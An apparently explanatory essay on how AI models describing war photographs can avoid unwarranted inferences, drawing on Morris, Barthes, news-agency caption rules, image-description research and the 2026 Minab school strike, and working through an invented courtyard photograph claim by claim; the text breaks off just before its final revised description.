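# How AI systems should describe photographs from war zones without inviting unwarranted inferences

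## What a photograph can show and what a description adds

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, including photographs from wars. A description sets out what a photograph shows, using the image and any material that came with it. A caption comes from someone who knows, or claims to know, how the picture came about, and who publishes the words with it. The main hazard in describing war photographs is the unwarranted inference, a belief about the pictured scene that neither the image nor any reliable accompanying source supports. Readers can form such a belief even when every sentence in the description is true.

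An invented photograph of a courtyard shows how. A man kneels by a blanket-covered shape before a block of flats with collapsed upper floors. Another man stands behind him with a rifle. There is smoke. The file has no caption and no metadata (the record of time, place and camera settings that a camera can store with a picture). A cautious description might run:

> A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket. Another man stands behind him, holding a rifle. The upper floors of a block of flats have collapsed, and there is smoke. The photograph does not show what is under the blanket or what damaged the building.

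A more vivid one might run:

> The upper floors of this block of flats have collapsed, and air strikes can cause such damage. There is smoke in the courtyard. A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket. In war, families often have to cover their own dead.

The vivid description leaves its reader sure that an air strike hit the building and killed a relative of the kneeling man, although none of its sentences is demonstrably false. The photograph supports neither belief. Shelling or a gas explosion could have brought the floors down, possibly long before the picture was taken. The blanket may cover a body, an injured person or somebody's belongings. The kneeling man may be a medic, a neighbour or the prisoner of the man with the rifle. The vivid description also omits the rifle, the one detail that might have made a reader consider a shooting.

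The vivid description fails because it presents a guess as a finding to people who want to learn about the scene. Even if it later emerged that an air strike had killed the man's brother, the description would still be bad, because it would have made readers just as certain if a gas main had exploded.

### What one frame records

A photograph records the light that reached a camera from one position over a very short time. It can show surfaces, shapes, lettering and how people and things were arranged. The courtyard picture is good evidence that one man was kneeling and another was holding a rifle. It does not show what either man did a minute earlier, why he was there, or who was behind the camera.

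In *Not Every Picture Tells a Story*, the documentary filmmaker Errol Morris (2004) discussed a videotape from Falluja in which a US Marine shoots an Iraqi prisoner dead. The tape made the killing much harder to deny, but it did not show what the Marine was thinking, what orders he had, or why his unit was holding the man. Answering those questions required an investigation, in which the tape was one piece of evidence. A video at least preserves the order of events, which a single photograph does not. Morris also pointed out that the photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison did show the torture and abuse they seemed to show, as investigators later established.

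Errol Morris's best-known case concerns the order in which two photographs were taken. Roger Fenton photographed the same view of a road twice during the Crimean War. Cannonballs lie beside the road in both pictures, but on it in only one. The critic Susan Sontag wrote that Fenton had scattered the balls across the road to make a more warlike second picture. In /Film's *A Conversation With Errol Morris On The Nature Of Truth*, Morris objected that Sontag seemed to have worked out the order by imagining what Fenton intended, and asked how she could know that. He travelled to Crimea to look for an answer. His objection is to her method, so it would stand even if she had the order right. Describers of war photographs are also prone to assuming a motive and inferring the order of events from it.

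### Where truth and falsity come in

Morris drew a more general conclusion in a 2007 essay for *The New York Times*, arguing that a photograph without a caption or context is neither true nor false. In his view, asking whether a photograph is true means asking whether some statement or belief about it is true. For example, "This is the Lusitania" can be true or false of the ship in a picture, and the answer may be different for another statement about the same picture. *Truth and Photographs* (Schneier, 2007) reproduces the central passage.

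A photograph can therefore be used to deceive without altering it. Boing Boing (2008) quoted Morris on the easiest method: "All you need to do is change the caption." His example was the photographs that Colin Powell presented to the United Nations in 2003 as part of the case for war. The pictures themselves were blurred aerial views of buildings and vehicles in Iraq.

Faked photographs can deceive people without any caption, which seems to count against Morris's view. In the essays collected as *Image, Music, Text* (1977), the French critic Roland Barthes recalled a picture that circulated in the American press in 1951 and reputedly led to Senator Millard Tydings losing his seat. Someone had joined two separate images to show Tydings in conversation with the Communist leader Earl Browder. Morris can reply that the false thing is the belief that the two men met, since his wording covers beliefs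 as well as captions. But if the beliefs that viewers form for themselves count, a describer has to consider what the reader will believe at the end, as well as whether each sentence is true.

Barthes explained how words produce those beliefs. He argued that a photograph reproduces a scene without first dividing it into signs, whereas language has to divide it. The courtyard photograph shows fabric with something beneath it, and a describer must pick a noun such as "shape", "bundle" or "body". Barthes concluded that describing a photograph always adds a meaning, however exact the writer tries to be. He was right, but some nouns add much more than others. "Body" implies that a dead person lies under the fabric, which "shape" leaves open.

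Barthes used the term "anchorage" for the way text settles a picture's meaning. Any image allows several readings, and the words beside it narrow them down. Sometimes the words only help identify what is shown. Barthes was unsure what was on the plate in one advertisement until he read in the caption that it was rice and tuna fish with mushrooms. Words can also steer interpretation. An advertisement for preserves showed a few fruits scattered around a ladder, which might have suggested a poor harvest, but the caption "as if from your own garden" turned them into a sign of home growing.

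Words can also make readers see something in a picture that was never there. Barthes cited a headline over a photograph of Elizabeth and Philip leaving a plane that read, "They were near to death, their faces prove it." When the photograph was taken, the couple did not yet know about the accident they had escaped, but a reader of the headline still sees fear in their faces. Barthes thought this effect is hardest to notice when the text sits close to the image, because a caption seems merely to repeat what the picture shows. He argued from examples, without measurements, and acknowledged that isolating the units of meaning in a photograph might take tests that varied its elements. If he was right about closeness, machine descriptions are an extreme case for readers who cannot see the picture, because they cannot check the description against it.

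### How a model turns a picture into text

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. Many encoders first cut the picture into small squares called patches. In Anthropic's Claude models, a patch measures 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 rows of 36 patches, or 1,296 in all. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts it based on the other patches, so the vector for a patch showing part of a blanket also reflects the man kneeling next to it.

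A component called a projector then converts these vectors into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, reports that most current large vision-language models have this design. The language model receives the converted patches and the user's request as one sequence, and it writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In symbols:

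$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Here *V* stands for the patches, *T* for the request and *Y* for an answer of *L* tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each token depends on the patches, the request and the tokens already written. Once the model has written "killed in the", those words influence the next word along with the picture. The model learns these probabilities in training. *LatentLens* (2026) describes a common step in which the language model learns to predict the captions that accompany images. The people who wrote those captions often knew things that the pictures do not show.

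The model works only from the image patches and the request, and has no access to the courtyard itself. A photographer who stood there could have walked round the building, asked the kneeling man his name or waited to see who lifted the blanket. The model often receives even less than the original file contained. Anthropic's guide states that Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI's states that its models process neither metadata nor original file names. A time and location stored in the file therefore reach the model only if someone copies them into the request. A model with a search tool may find other copies of the picture, which gives it more documents as evidence, but it still cannot observe the scene.

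Resizing also removes detail. According to Anthropic's guide, an image 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to 2,576 pixels on its high-resolution models and to 1,456 on the others. An armband 40 pixels wide would shrink to about 27 or 15 pixels, both narrower than a single patch. The same guide warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated, so a description that begins "this photograph shows" assumes something the model cannot reliably check.

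### What a sentence suggests, assumes and claims

Two ideas from the study of language explain how the vivid description works and why some similar descriptions are worse. The first is implicature, something a sentence suggests without stating it and the speaker could withdraw without contradiction. In the standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan understands that she is not going, but she could cancel the suggestion by adding that she might be able to leave early. If she does have to work but knows she will be at the party, she has misled Alan without lying. That distinction may matter in judging Barb, but Alan ends up with the same false belief as if she had lied.

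The opening sentence of the vivid description works by implicature. A remark about what air strikes can do seems to have no point unless an air strike happened here, so the reader infers that one did. H. P. Grice, the philosopher who introduced the term, was concerned with what speakers mean. It is debatable whether a language model means anything, but the reader draws the inference either way.

A presupposition is an assumption built into a sentence. "After the air strike, a man kneels in the courtyard" presupposes that there was an air strike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists clauses beginning with "after" among the common triggers of presuppositions. Presuppositions typically survive when the writer turns the sentence into a question, negates it or adds "perhaps". "Perhaps the man knelt down after the air strike" casts doubt on when he knelt, but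 still presupposes the strike. A hedge (a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain) may therefore not apply to the most doubtful part of a sentence. The writer also can't cancel the assumption by adding a denial, because "After the air strike, a man kneels, but there was no air strike" makes no sense.

What a description asserts outright falls into three kinds:

- Visible claims, which a person can check against the image: "A man is holding a rifle."
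- Inferred claims, which add background knowledge: "The man with the rifle is a soldier."
- Attributed claims, which report what a named source has stated: "The mayor said that a missile hit the building."

The courtyard photograph came with no source, so an honest description of it contains no attributed claims. It may contain inferred claims, and some of these are safe, such as the claim that the building once had intact upper floors.

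People go from describing what is visible to making unsafe inferences without noticing. Van Miltenburg (2017), in *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli*, examined Flickr30K, a collection of about 30,000 images that online workers had described for researchers. One image shows police officers around a person in a grey sweatshirt. One worker wrote that three policemen were standing around someone. Two others wrote that the officers were arresting someone, though the officers might have been helping a person who had fallen. The instructions had told the workers not to speculate. Van Miltenburg suspected that they speculated because nobody had told them what the descriptions were for, so they didn't know what would be useful and included as much as they could. The paper proposed an experiment to test that idea. It also raises the practical question of who will use a description.

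### Who needs the description

Van Miltenburg notes that one of the main reasons for building automatic description systems is to make images accessible to visually impaired people. A blind reader can't check the vivid description against the picture, and may tell others that the photograph showed an air strike. An empty description does a different harm by leaving out what sighted readers see at once. An automatic system of the mid-2010s described the picture of the police officers as "A group of people are walking down the street." Current models write far more detailed text, but an over-cautious one can be just as uninformative. "People outdoors near a building" would leave out the rifle, the blanket and the ruined flats.

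A newspaper editor might search the day's incoming pictures by their descriptions, and won't find a picture whose description is empty. But if a description includes a guess about an air strike and that guess ends up in the published caption, the newspaper has reported an event without evidence and may have blamed the wrong side.

Archives that hold possible evidence of war crimes depend on search even more heavily, since nobody can look through every file. An investigator looking into shootings would search for armed men near possible casualties. The vivid description mentions an air strike but no rifle, so it would keep the courtyard photograph out of the results, as would "people outdoors". The wrong description can also mislead an investigator who reads it before looking at the image, because the picture may then appear to confirm it, as the royal faces confirmed the headline.

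Someone checking a viral post usually wants to know whether the picture supports the place, date and culprit given in the post. A description that rephrases the post's story looks like independent confirmation, even though the model has added no evidence. A description with no detail gives the person nothing to check the post against, so they continue to rely on its caption to interpret the picture.

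## What news agencies require of a caption

News agencies supply photographs to newspapers, broadcasters and websites whose editors were not at the scene and depend on the caption to learn what a picture shows. The three largest agencies, the Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP), have written detailed rules for captions. These rules would exclude most of the vivid description of the courtyard photograph. But the agencies wrote them for photographers, who, unlike a model, have been at the scene.

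### The rules as a checklist

Where no other organisation is named, the rule comes from an older edition of the Reuters handbook, with caption examples from 2006.

1. Answer five questions: who is in the picture, where and when the photographer took it, what it shows, and why a subject is doing a particular thing. The Associated Press, in *Write a caption*, makes three elements mandatory in the first sentence: who is pictured and what is going on, the place, and the date.
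2. Give a source for contentious information, such as a death toll in a conflict. In *Telling the Story*, the Associated Press extends this to anything that someone could reasonably dispute.
3. Attribute actions that the photographer did not see. AP gives the example of an accident scene where several people died, "according to police". World Press Photo, which runs a photojournalism contest, has the same rule in its 2026 guidance, *What is required in captions?*, in almost the same words.
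4. Do not assume what happened, "even when a situation seems likely". Photographers should explain only what they witnessed and give a source for everything else, unless they are certain of it.
5. Do not assume what a person is thinking. Reuters rejects a caption in which the footballer David Beckham "ponders his future" after a World Cup defeat.
6. Do not tie people to a group or activity without evidence. A 2016 revision of Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* gives the example of an ordinary person leaving a bank, pictured above a caption about customer fraud.
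7. State whether the photographer worked on an organised or escorted visit, unless the photographer was truly free to work independently.
8. State when people acted as they did because the media were there. In one of Reuters' examples, the Nobel laureate Wangari Maathai "hugs a tree for photographers".
9. Name whoever supplied a picture that the agency did not take. In its later *Standards & Values*, Reuters considers the label "handout" insufficient and asks for something like "U.S. Army Photo".
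10. Identify archive pictures as archive pictures, as AP requires.
11. Leave nothing out deliberately, and question the people who supply facts. AFP (2018) tells its journalists to ask where an aid worker learned a casualty toll.
12. Correct errors openly. When AP corrects a caption, it sends the photograph out again, labelled as a correction.

The rule against likely assumptions excludes any mention of an air strike in a description of the courtyard, and the rule about thoughts excludes any mention of grief. The bank example applies to the man with the rifle, because standing near a covered shape does not show that he shot someone, or that anyone did. AFP's rule against deliberate omissions is also relevant, because the vivid description left out the rifle.

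AP reserves a caption's second sentence for context and warns that errors often occur there. The vivid description consists largely of such context. A caption in AP's *Telling the Story* separates description from context better. The first sentence describes a naked man shouting before he jumps from a ledge in Times Square. The second sentence begins "Police said" and gives his condition after a jump of about 16 feet.

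### How the rules have changed

The 2016 revision of the Reuters rules added the bank example and another about a rally for same-sex marriage. Someone marching there probably supports same-sex marriage, but a caption should not suggest that the person is gay. Reuters did not say whether a caption may call the marcher a supporter. Its general ban on likely assumptions suggests not, and "marches at a rally for same-sex marriage" is informative enough.

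The 2016 revision also dropped the older edition's requirement that captions make clear when the media's presence had produced the behaviour in the picture. Under the new text, photographers should instead be aware of their influence and recognise attempts by "parties with an agenda" to manipulate how an event looks. Captions must still disclose posed pictures and escorted visits, but readers are less protected, because a photographer's awareness helps them only if the photographer shares it in the caption. World Press Photo's *Code of ethics* still requires entrants to disclose in the caption any direct influence on the scene.

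By May 2024 the public Reuters standards page had no section on captions, though Reuters may well keep such rules elsewhere. The page still included two principles relevant to captions: a Reuters journalist or camera is generally the best source on a witnessed event, and journalists should be explicit about what they don't know. AFP first published its code in 2016. According to AFP, the current version has nine sections, including one on images and one on artificial intelligence that was added after 2016.

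### The Nis caption, clause by clause

The older Reuters handbook's examples of good captions include one for Desmond Boylan's photograph of a dead man in the town of Nis, taken during NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. The caption's two sentences combine claims with very different support.

| Words in the caption | Support for the claim | Could the picture alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "A man lies dead in the street" | Boylan was there | He is lying in a street; death may or may not be evident |
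| "May 7" | Boylan knew the date | No |
| "after a NATO daylight air raid" | None given | No |
| "near a market over the town of Nis" | Boylan was there, though he may not have seen where the raid took place | Only if stalls or signs are visible |
| "The Yugoslav army took media to show them damage" | The journalists' own experience | No |
| "it said the raid caused to two residential areas and a hospital" | The Yugoslav army | No |

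The second sentence is stronger because readers learn from it that one side in the war brought the journalists to the scene and gave the account of the damage. They can then allow for the army's interest in showing journalists a hospital rather than a barracks.

The first sentence is less careful. The word "after" presupposes the raid and invites the reader to conclude that it killed the man. Reuters gives no source for either point, since "it said" in the second sentence applies only to the damage. The caption also leaves open whether Boylan saw the raid or arrived later with the army. He or his editors may have had good evidence, such as a statement from NATO, and Reuters allows unsourced claims when its journalists are certain, but the reader can't tell whether either was the case. If Boylan did not see the raid, AP's rule on unseen actions would require a source for it. Without a source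 for what killed the man, a strict caption would have to leave the cause of death open.

Suppose someone gives a model this photograph with its caption and asks for a shorter version. The model might cut the army's tour as a detail about the press, and the reader would lose the warning about who chose the scene. Or it might write that Reuters reported damage to a hospital, when Reuters reported only that the army had claimed it. A sound summary keeps both sources in place:

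Reuters' caption says the man is dead and places him in Nis after a NATO air raid. The Yugoslav army, which took journalists to see the damage, said the raid had hit two residential areas and a hospital.

### Pictures the agency did not take

Agencies also distribute handouts, pictures supplied by an outside party such as an army, a charity or a palace. An editor who receives one was not at the scene and has only the file and someone's account of it. A model describing a photograph is in much the same position, so the handout rules suit it better than the rules for staff photographers.

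For video from third parties, the older Reuters handbook requires scripts to identify the source and to be cautious about the content. In its example, the script says that video from a website a group is known to use "purports to show" an event. If Reuters cannot verify what the video shows or when it was filmed, the script should say so.

Writers use "purports to show" to report a claim without endorsing it, so someone must have made that claim. Nobody has claimed anything about the courtyard photograph. A model that wrote "this photograph purports to show the aftermath of an air strike" would be the one introducing the idea of an air strike, while appearing to doubt it. If the picture came from a social media post that blamed an air strike, the model could use the phrase, but naming the claimant is clearer: "The account that posted this picture wrote that an air strike had hit the building."

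When AP's staff cannot communicate with the photographer, they add a fuller disclaimer, quoted in Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos*, that AP is "unable to independently verify the authenticity, content, location or date" of the handout. These four properties are worth keeping separate because an authentic picture can still come with the wrong date. AP's staff also look for supporting evidence by comparing the picture with weather reports and checking whether the shadows match the light source and the clothing fits the region.

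AP's phrase "unable to verify" suggests that someone tried. A model that has only looked at the picture would give a false impression of its own work by using that phrase. It could accurately write, "I have not checked where or when this photograph was taken." Either wording may or may not make readers more careful.

### Which rules work without a witness

"Explain only what you have witnessed" does not literally apply to a model. The agencies' rules can still apply, because photographers also often arrive after the event, and the rule about unseen actions exists for that situation. A photographer can write some of a caption from observation and must attribute the rest. A model needs a source for everything that is not visible in the picture.

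Several rules apply unchanged to a model, because they restrict what a writer adds and require no access to the scene. A model can avoid assuming a likely cause, what someone is thinking, or a link between a person and a nearby crime. It can also attribute a death toll to its source and mention a rifle that complicates the story.

Other rules need rewording for AI systems. A developer can replace "witnessed" with "visible in the image, or attributed to a named source", which is a stricter standard. A photographer who saw a soldier fire before taking the picture can write that the soldier fired, even if the picture shows only a man with a lowered rifle. A model given the same picture can write this only if it also has the photographer's account.

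The exception for facts the journalist is certain of also needs narrowing. An editor can ask a photographer how they know something, and the photographer might have spoken to a doctor or seen the aircraft. A model may word a guess about an air strike as confidently as a visible fact. The exception should therefore cover only undisputed general knowledge. For example, once a reliable caption has placed a photograph in Nis, a model can add that the town is about 200 kilometres south of Belgrade.

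AP's requirement that every caption give a place and date needs the most care when applied to AI descriptions. An agency that lacks these details can hold the picture until it reaches the photographer, and Reuters required photographers to remain contactable until publication for this reason. A model with a blind user waiting for an answer has no one to contact. If a developer turns AP's formula into a form with compulsory fields for place and date, those fields must accept "unknown" so that the model doesn't have to leave the form incomplete or make something up.

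The present tense in agency captions also needs a date to be clear. A caption dated May 7 can safely say "A man lies dead in the street," but a reader may take the same sentence in an undated description as today's news.

A model that has only the image cannot meet the rules about the circumstances of the photograph. It cannot tell whether an army brought the photographer to the courtyard, whether someone asked the man with the rifle to stand where he does, or why the other man is kneeling. Reuters asks its photographers to answer "why" but forbids them to guess at thoughts, and they can meet both requirements by asking the subject. A model can only pass on a reason or a disclosure that came with the picture. It should also avoid words such as "candid" or "spontaneous", which imply that nobody staged the scene.

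A user can ask the model a follow-up question, such as "Are you sure it was an air strike?", but without new material the model may only produce a better-worded answer. A call to the photographer can provide new information.

News industry policies on AI are consistent with giving a model's description less weight than a witness's account. AP tells its staff to treat any output from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material. Getty Images, a large supplier of news photographs, permits AI tools in writing captions only with human review and verification. Both policies make a person responsible for checking the model's text before it reaches readers, whereas someone using a chatbot directly gets text that no editor has checked. An editor can confirm from the image alone that a man has a rifle, but needs the photographer's record or some other evidence to confirm the date.

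### When agencies break their own rules

News agencies themselves break these rules under deadline, so it may seem odd to hold a model to them. In March 2024 Kensington Palace issued a family photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her children. The Los Angeles Times' *AP retracts Kate Middleton photo 'because it appeared to be manipulated'* (2024) recounts how AP distributed the picture and withdrew it hours later. AP told its clients, "At closer inspection it appears that the source has manipulated the image." AFP's notice cited only "an editorial issue", according to Press Gazette's *Four news agencies withdraw manipulated Kate family photo*. That explanation fell short of the transparent correction that AFP's code promises.

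Some caption errors have causes other than speed. Poynter's *AP corrects caption on photo first published in 1945* concerns a photograph from the Second World War. The original caption identified it as prisoners carrying dead and wounded comrades on the Bataan Death March, the forced march of Allied prisoners in the Philippines in April 1942. According to the corrected caption, later information strongly suggests that the photograph shows a burial detail at Camp O'Donnell, a prison camp. If so, the original caption named the wrong event and probably misidentified some of the men as wounded, since a burial detail carries the dead. A caption that said only that men were carrying other men would not have needed correction.

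These cases do not show how often agencies publish bad captions, and the palace case was a failure to catch an altered image rather than a caption error. They are also weak evidence against the rules, because AP withdrew the palace picture by applying its own standards, and AFP wrote its code in response to a mistake. Michèle Léridon, then AFP's global news director, told iMediaEthics in *New Ethics Guidelines for Agence France-Presse* that work on the code began after "an erroneous story" had damaged the newsroom, clients and the public.

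Corrections to captions count against treating an agency's caption as proof. A model that receives the 1945 photograph with its original caption should write that AP identified the scene as the Death March. That sentence stays true after the correction, and readers can see whose information to check. The agency's reputation is still a reason to give its caption more weight than one from an anonymous post.

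Agencies can also correct their mistakes in ways a chatbot usually cannot. AP knows which clients receive its pictures and can tell them all to stop using one. A model may describe a picture to one person in a private conversation, and that person may repeat the description to others before anyone notices an error. No editor will send that person a correction, so the model has more reason than an agency to leave a doubtful claim out of its first answer.

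## Separating what is visible from what is inferred

The describer needs to check a draft claim by claim rather than sentence by sentence, because one sentence can contain several claims with very different support. "A father mourns his son after an air strike" contains at least five: a man is present, he has a son, the son is dead, the man is grieving, and an air strike happened earlier. A photograph might support only the first.

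### The sorting procedure

1. List every claim in the draft, one to a line. A claim is anything that could be false while the rest of the draft was true. Include whatever the sentences presuppose or would lead a reader to assume.
2. Mark each claim as visible, inferred or attributed, depending on whether it rests on the image, on background knowledge or on a named source.
3. Give each claim a verdict. Keep it if the image supports it as worded, or if it adds only safe background knowledge. Generalise it if the image supports a broader claim, so that "soldier" becomes "man with a rifle". Attribute it if a named source made it and the reader has a use for it. Otherwise, drop it.
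4. Look at the image again and add anything visible that could change the reader's conclusions, such as a rifle that the draft left out.
5. Rewrite the description and list its claims once more, because joining two facts can create a third. "The upper floors have collapsed, leaving a man on his knees" implies that the collapse explains why he is kneeling.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020, final version 2022) sets standards for investigating war crimes using publicly available online material. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the University of California, Berkeley. Investigators who follow it start by listing facts, assumptions and unknowns, and they record every assumption as an assumption. Otherwise an early guess can determine what they search for and so what they find. Similarly, once a model has written "air strike", it is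 more likely to go on to mention a missile and a death toll.

### Six common inferences about people

*Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) introduced the term "unwarranted inference" to research on image description. Flickr30K is a collection of crowdsourced image descriptions, and the paper challenged the underlying assumption that people given only a picture will describe only what it shows.

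A later paper, *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018), includes a shortened version of the workers' instructions. Workers had to write a single simple sentence of under 100 characters, describe the prominent people and objects, mention only what appears in the image, and get the activities right. One rule read, "Do not make unfounded assumptions about what is occurring."

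Many workers made such assumptions anyway. In van Miltenburg's main example, a bald man with crossed arms and a blond woman stand indoors, looking at each other. One of the five workers who described the picture wrote roughly that. Another wrote, "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture." The other three described a manager discussing an employee's job performance, a boss criticising a "hot" girl, and two employees talking about work. The workers could not tell from the photograph what the pair were discussing or who managed whom. Van Miltenburg attributed the guess about rank to the stereotype that the man is more likely to be the manager.

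After inspecting part of the collection, van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences into six categories. All six have counterparts in war photography:

| Category | What workers wrote in Flickr30K | War-zone counterpart | What the image might support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | A man is scolding a worker | "A soldier interrogates a prisoner" | "A man in uniform faces a seated man" |
| Ethnicity | People who look Asian are Chinese or Japanese | "A Kurdish woman waits at a checkpoint" | "A woman stands at a barrier across a road" |
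| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game | "Residents evacuate the town" | "People carry bags along a road" |
| Goal | A man fastens his climbing harness to have some fun | "A boy searches the rubble for his family" | "A boy crouches on rubble" |
| Relation | Older people near children are their parents | "A mother carries her daughter to safety" | "A woman carries a girl" |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer | "A militant keeps watch from a roof" | "A man with a rifle stands on a roof" |

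The categories overlap. "Evacuate", for example, names an event and also attributes a goal to the people on the road. This overlap does not affect the sorting, because the verdict depends on a claim's support, not its category. The list is most useful as a reminder of what to look for in a draft. It does not show how common each error is, since van Miltenburg collected examples without counting them.

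### Inferences about events

The most consequential claims about a war photograph often concern what caused the damage, which weapon was used, who fired it, the order of events and the size of the attack. The investigation of one attack in 2026 shows how much evidence such claims need. On February 28 a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike in the US-Israeli war against Iran, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

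A photograph can support a claim about the cause of damage if it shows the cause, such as a missile about to hit a wall. A crater or a hole punched through a roof is weaker evidence, and a collapsed floor is weaker still. Even specialists find damage hard to interpret. GIJN's *Beginner’s Guide to Identifying Explosive Ordnance in Social Media Imagery*, which Andro Mathewson wrote for the investigative group Bellingcat, leaves out craters and blast damage and focuses on unexploded weapons, which are generally easier to identify.

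Much of the evidence about the cause of the damage at Minab came from satellite images. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) described strike points on a health clinic and other buildings near the school, which three independent experts confirmed. The pattern suggested a precision air strike on a neighbouring military complex. A photograph taken from in front of the ruined school could not have shown that pattern.

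OHCHR tells investigators to develop several working hypotheses without favouring any. A describer can do this quickly by listing the ordinary explanations for what is visible and checking which the image rules out. The courtyard photograph does not rule out an air strike, shelling or a gas explosion, so the description should mention the collapse and leave out the cause.

To identify a weapon, Mathewson first checks that the image is authentic. He then looks for any writing on the object, and then examines its colours, followed by its shape and size. If the type is still unclear, he considers the place, the date and any objects nearby. His example is an object reportedly photographed in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. It has no visible writing, and rust obscures its original colour. Mathewson uses its fins and sealing rings to identify it as mortar ammunition, but he doesn't name the model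 because nothing in the picture shows it. He calls every online identification preliminary. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, similarly describes the identifications in its munitions database as tentative, although experts have reviewed all the images.

People are also tempted to name a weapon from its smoke. Non-specialists still misunderstand smoke munitions, according to a guide by ARES, a weapons-research consultancy, on telling white phosphorus shells from another kind of smoke shell. White phosphorus burns people severely, so calling a white cloud "white phosphorus" makes a serious accusation based only on its colour.

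Good evidence of what an object is may still leave open where it came from. Iran's state broadcaster showed missile fragments near the ruins in Minab and described them as the remains of the American missile that had hit the school. Experts found components consistent with a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, but TIME (2026) could not verify the images or where anyone had collected the fragments. According to Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*, *The New York Times* had matched a circuit board and another component to Tomahawk remnants from Yemen. That match is evidence about the type of missile. It does not show that these particular pieces came from the school. A description of the pictures could read:

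> Metal fragments are on display near a ruined building. Iran's state broadcaster said they came from the American missile that hit the school in Minab.

Photographs rarely show who fired. A picture of a man shooting or a missile leaving a marked launcher would support a claim about that shot, but connecting the shot to particular damage requires more evidence. WGBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) describes footage, posted by an Iranian news agency, of a missile hitting a building that was probably the clinic in the school's walled compound. Jeffrey Lewis, a professor of global security, judged the missile consistent with a Tomahawk, though the video's quality made exact identification difficult. In Q Radio's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike*, the weapons specialist N. R. Jenzen-Jones concluded that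 the strike was American, because Israel is not known to have Tomahawks.

That conclusion depends on knowing which countries were fighting and what weapons they own, which the footage doesn't show. It also concerns only the missile in the video, so blaming the United States for the damage to the school requires evidence that the school was part of the same attack. The US military had published footage of Tomahawk launches from that day, but as Q Radio pointed out, this did not show that any of those missiles had hit the school.

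President Trump blamed Iran, contradicting analyses by several news organisations, as Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* addressed similar claims about Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Evidence beyond the images later supported the case for American responsibility. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* cites media reports that a preliminary US military investigation had found an American strike likely. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the attack violated the law of war.

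If a user asks who hit the school and a reliable source confirms that the photograph shows Minab, a model with access to this reporting should use it. Answering only that the photograph does not show who fired would withhold what investigators have found. The model should attribute the finding to the investigators so that the user does not think it came from the photograph.

A single frame sometimes contains evidence of the order of events. In the Minab video, smoke is already rising from the school's part of the compound when the missile hits the other building, and WGBH concluded that the school had probably been hit shortly before. The smoke is better evidence for the order than for "shortly", because a fire can burn for hours. Bellingcat used the position of the sun in several videos to estimate when they were filmed, and placed the damage to the school in the first of two waves of strikes.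 In the courtyard photograph, the floors collapsed before the picture was taken, but the man with the rifle may have arrived before or after the collapse. A describer should be wary of "still", "now" and "aftermath", which imply a sequence.

Claims about scale usually concern things outside the frame. A photograph of one ruined building is not enough to support a description of "widespread destruction". At Minab, NPR used satellite images to find damaged buildings that early reports had missed. One video that Bellingcat examined, filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten missiles landing. Counting the dead requires other evidence, such as hospital and burial records. News organisations gave death tolls of about 165, between 165 and 180, and at least 175, the last two from Iranian media. An AI system that includes a death toll should name its source and not choose a number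 because the damage looks severe enough to fit it.

### The courtyard photograph, claim by claim

Suppose a model produces this draft for the courtyard photograph:

> Moments after an air strike, a father kneels over his son's body in the courtyard of a block of flats. A soldier stands guard with a rifle. The missile brought down the upper floors, and smoke still rises from the ruins. Dozens are feared dead.

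Its four sentences contain at least thirteen claims:

| Claim | Mark | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is kneeling | Visible | Keep | His posture is clear |
| A dead body lies under the blanket | Inferred | Generalise to "a shape under a blanket" | The blanket hides whatever is there |
| The dead person is the man's son | Inferred | Drop | Nothing visible shows kinship |
| The scene is the courtyard of a block of flats | Inferred | Keep | The building's form supports this; who was using it is a separate question |
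| There was an air strike | Inferred | Drop | Other causes could leave the same damage, and no source reports a strike |
| It happened moments earlier | Inferred | Drop | Smoke does not show how much time has passed |
| Another man is holding a rifle | Visible | Keep | The man and the weapon are in view |
| He is a soldier | Inferred | Generalise to "man" | Police officers, militia members and civilians also carry rifles |
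| He is standing guard | Inferred | Generalise to "stands behind him" | The frame shows his position but not his purpose |
| The upper floors have collapsed | Visible | Keep | The damage is in view |
| A missile brought them down | Inferred | Drop | No missile or fragment is visible |
| The smoke comes from the ruins | Inferred | Generalise to "there is smoke" | Something behind the building may be burning |
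| Dozens of people are feared dead | Attributed, but with no source | Drop | The wording suggests a report that does not exist |

The surviving claims produce this description:

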